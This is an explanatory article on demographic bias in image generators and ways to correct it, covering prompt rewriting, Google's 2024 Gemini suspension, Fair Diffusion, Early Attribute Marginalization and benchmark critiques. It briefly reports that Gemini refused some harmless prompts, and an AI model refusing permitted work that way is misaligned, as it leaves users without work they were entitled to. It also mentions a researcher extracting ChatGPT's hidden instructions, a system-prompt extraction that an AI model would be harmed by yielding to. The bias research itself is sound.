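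Some rewrites changed details that users had specified. In one case, the rewrite added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a request for tiny potato kings in a palace of golden potatoes. Describing one person also affected how others in the image looked. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist beside him, whose race the prompt did not give, tended to look Asian too.

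Rewriting prompts did less to change how disabled people appeared. OpenAI's examples include detailed, flattering prompts about a blind athlete and a deaf artist, yet the pictures often showed coverings over the eyes or ears. Lichtenberg and colleagues also found blindfolds in images from other models. A rewritten prompt can specify who is blind, but the image model still depicts blindness based on what it learned in training.

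*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) relays Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben's account of instructions that Leben extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023. The instructions required the system to give people in its images a gender and an ancestry, and to assign different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". A month later, the instructions no longer included the rule.

Products with such rules can end up with the opposite skew. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), two Stable Diffusion models drew only men for "CEO", while OpenAI's model drew 78% women. An over-corrected prompt might explain this result, but the models also differ in their data and training. *Newer Is Not Fairer* compared models on five occupations and found that the later GPT-image-1 was only slightly less skewed than the open models.

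### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people in early February 2024, and Google suspended the feature about three weeks later. Users had asked for Nazi-era German soldiers and received racially diverse groups. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) reports that the app also included non-white people in pictures of the US Founding Fathers.

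Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

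Google did not say whether the tuning changed the prompts, the image model or both. Either way, the episode is good evidence that a late intervention can override the training data, because photographs of German soldiers from the 1940s overwhelmingly show white men.

A historically false picture does not by itself prove that a company added diversity. For *When a black viking meets a black slave trader*, published in Africa Is Country, Alenichev, Kingori and Peeters Grietens gave Midjourney the prompt "British slave trader" 100 times. The traders were Black in 96 of the images, and for "British slave owner" the owners were Black in 81 of 100. Midjourney may have had a diversity rule, but the model could also have learned to associate the word "slave" with Black people and applied that association to the wrong person in the scene. The cause is clear in Gemini's case because Google admitted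 adding diversity.

In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) conclude that recent corrections backfired by either failing to produce diverse people or adding diversity where it did not belong. A fixed rule for rewriting prompts is prone to both errors because it relies on a few words to determine whether the subject's race and gender can vary.

### Prompt rewriting in 2026

OpenAI's products still rewrite image prompts. According to Popular AI, the documentation for the company's Responses API, which developers use to build on its models, states that the system revises these prompts automatically and returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt". This does not show that the revisions add race or gender. OpenAI wrote in its March 2025 system card that its demographic choices might not match particular populations and that the system should follow a user's stated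 preference.

The revised-prompt field would let an auditor tell whether the language model or a later step introduced a detail, which the finished picture alone doesn't show. If "a person" becomes "a young man" in the revised prompt, the language model added the age and gender. If the revised prompt still says "a person" and the picture shows a man, a later step added the gender.

Rewriting prompts has drawbacks even without a demographic rule. Popular AI cites a study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images. Automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2, presumably because it altered details people had chosen carefully. A 2026 revision of the study found that rewriting helps with some tasks and harms others.

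### Changing the picture as it forms

A developer can also leave both the prompt and the trained model alone and intervene while the image takes shape. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, do this in three steps:

1. A lookup table flags prompts that contain a known biased concept, such as "firefighter".
2. The system picks a gender at random, using odds that the user has set.
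3. As the system removes noise, it pushes the image towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse.

The push is an extra term γ, added to the estimate that ordinary guidance produces:

new estimate = guided estimate + γ

Friedrich and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 150 occupations, giving men and women even odds. The median share of women moved to within four percentage points of 50%, both for occupations that had leaned male and for those that had leaned female, and the rest of each picture changed little. Some individual occupations stayed further from 50%, as "dishwasher" did, partly because the model often drew the appliance. Instructions for non-binary people gave unreliable results.

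The weights and training data stayed the same, so Stable Diffusion could already draw female firefighters but did not do so by default. A lack of suitable training pictures therefore cannot fully explain their absence.

Later methods also accept any target proportions. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) includes an example of steering images towards 70% men and 30% women. A method that meets its target on one prompt may not do so on others, and *BiasIG* found that existing correction methods had only a limited effect.

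An even headcount also says nothing about how people appear. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, asked four models for a man and a woman in each of 20 occupations, starting each pair from the same noise. A vision-language model described the pictures without mentioning gender, and the team compared the descriptions. Men were more often doing the job, while women were more often idle or posing for the camera. To isolate what the occupation added, the team subtracted the difference found in plain portraits:

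role-specific gap = gap with an occupation − gap without one

The differences in activity and head position appeared only when the prompt named a job. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and model, although no prompt mentioned age.

The layout of a picture was mostly fixed within the first 10% to 20% of the steps. The team's correction, Early Attribute Marginalization (EAM), therefore acts early. For the first K steps, it follows the average of the network's predictions v for the two genders, and then it follows the user's request alone:

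steps 1 to K: ½ v(man) + ½ v(woman)
later steps: v(requested gender)

With Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, K was 10 out of 28 steps. Averaging tends to produce a layout that would suit either person, such as an engineer bent over a machine, without fixing the engineer's gender. The table compares EAM with other methods across the four models.

| Method | Role-specific gap left | Images with the requested gender | Computing cost |
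|---|---|---|---|
| Added instruction in the prompt | 82–86% | 97–100% | 1.0× |
| Neutral prompt first, then the request | 61–69% | 89–91% | 1.0× |
| One fixed gender first, then the request | 55–63% | 76–82% | 1.0× |
| Fair Diffusion, with concepts from the audit | 71–129% | 95–99% | 3–5× |
| EAM | 28–42% | 95–100% | 1.2× |

A figure above 100% means the method made the total gap larger. Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich and colleagues had not designed for this purpose, widened the gap on two models because it over-corrected, showing the man posing and the woman working. Chakraborty and colleagues also report that EAM cut the gap by 79% to 97%, but they used a score in which opposite differences can cancel out. The measure in the table is the better guide because it ignores the direction of the differences.

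Because EAM changes only the early steps, its success is strong evidence that those steps do much to determine whether a person is shown working or posing. EAM had less effect on features that form later. It reduced the gap in expression, clothing and jewellery by only 13% to 28%, and the age gap by 29% to 40%. The tests covered men and women but not race or disability, so it is unknown whether a similar method would stop a model from drawing a disabled person as passive.

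### Balanced people, the same two festivals

In *T2I-BiasBench*, Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues (2026) argue that tuning can balance the people in a model's images and still leave its depiction of a culture narrow. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with three smaller open models. For a magazine cover showing "the most beautiful person in the world", Gemini's images showed four ethnic groups in about equal numbers, while 74% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images showed white people. For "People celebrating a festival in India", every Gemini image showed Holi or Diwali.

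The evidence for this contrast is thin because it comes from one prompt about beauty and one about festivals, with only 15 Gemini images for each. A model that showed other festivals 18% of the time would still produce a set of 15 pictures without any of them about once in 20 attempts. Gemini does strongly favour the two festivals for this wording. But no prompt asked for other festivals, such as Onam or Bihu, by name, so the results don't show that Gemini cannot depict them.

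Gemini's demographic balance did not hold for the third prompt about people, where all 15 of its surgeons were women. Balestri's much larger audit also found little balance, with Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drawing almost only white people. The word "world" in the beauty prompt may have encouraged variety.

Jaiswal and colleagues attribute Gemini's ethnic balance to training on human feedback. Their comparison cannot isolate that effect because Gemini also differs from the open models in size, data and probably prompt handling. The labels are also weak because they come from keyword searches of machine-written captions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 got the best gender score for surgeons partly because masks and gowns hid the person's gender in 42% of its pictures.

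The paper reports a bias amplification score that does not match its own formula. The formula adds up how far each group's share is from an equal share, without comparing the shares to the training data. For a set of images in which every doctor is a woman, the formula gives 1 with two genders, but the paper reports 0 and concludes that Gemini did not reinforce a stereotype.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, like Gemini, drew almost only Holi and Diwali when depicting Indian festivals. A correction aimed at race and gender could plausibly leave this kind of cultural narrowness in place, because it isn't designed to widen the choice of festivals. Establishing this would require testing a model before and after tuning, across many cultures and with several prompts for each.

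### The world as it is, an even mix, or the user's choice

Every correction needs a target proportion of groups, but the designers of these tools often decline to choose one. Neither Friedrich and colleagues nor *FairGen* argues for a particular proportion. People disagree about whether a model should show the world as it is, an even mix of groups, or whatever the user specifies.

The best argument for depicting the world as it is, or was, is that people learn from pictures. In experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues, seeing six generated faces shifted viewers' beliefs about real groups, so an image of a racially mixed German army in 1943 could mislead someone about who fought for the Nazis. The argument is weaker when a prompt names a generic role, such as "a lawyer", without a date or country, because there is no single workforce to match. Matching real statistics can also reinforce a stigma,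 for example by showing most HIV patients as Black.

An even mix suits prompts that give no reason to prefer anyone. Friedrich and colleagues add that showing women in male-dominated jobs could encourage young people to consider them, and that a society might want to over-represent a group temporarily. But an even mix may not reflect any real place, and OpenAI conceded that its choices for DALL·E 3 might not match the make-up of "every, or even any" culture or region. The approach fails badly where facts limit who can appear, as in images of the Founding Fathers or the images of women with prostate cancer that Wiegand and colleagues found.

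Leaving the choice to users lets them fit the picture to its purpose, which the developer cannot know. It also moves some control away from a few large companies. But many people will type "a doctor" and accept what they get, so the developer still sets the default. Smith and colleagues call adding demographic words to prompts a "superficial patch" that shifts the burden of fairness to the user. Users can also ask for a more biased mix, and the model may not follow the prompt. Midjourney kept drawing Black children when researchers asked for white ones, and a user who specifies a woman engineer may get a woman posing beside a machine rather than working on it.

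For historical scenes, accuracy and the user's choice usually call for the same image, because the date and place are part of the request. Accuracy should therefore take priority over an even mix of people unless the user asks for an invented history. After the Gemini suspension, Raghavan similarly said that a prompt for "football players" could show a range of people, but that a prompt with a historical or cultural context should get an accurate picture.

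Generic roles are harder, but a varied default that users can override seems the most defensible choice. Black and female engineers exist, so showing them is accurate, and a model that draws only white men gives a false impression across thousands of pictures. This supports variety but does not settle the proportions, so a developer would still have to choose between an even split and something closer to the workforce. The system would also have to recognise the kind of prompt, which is difficult when one such as "a surgeon in the 1950s" is both a generic role and a historical scene.
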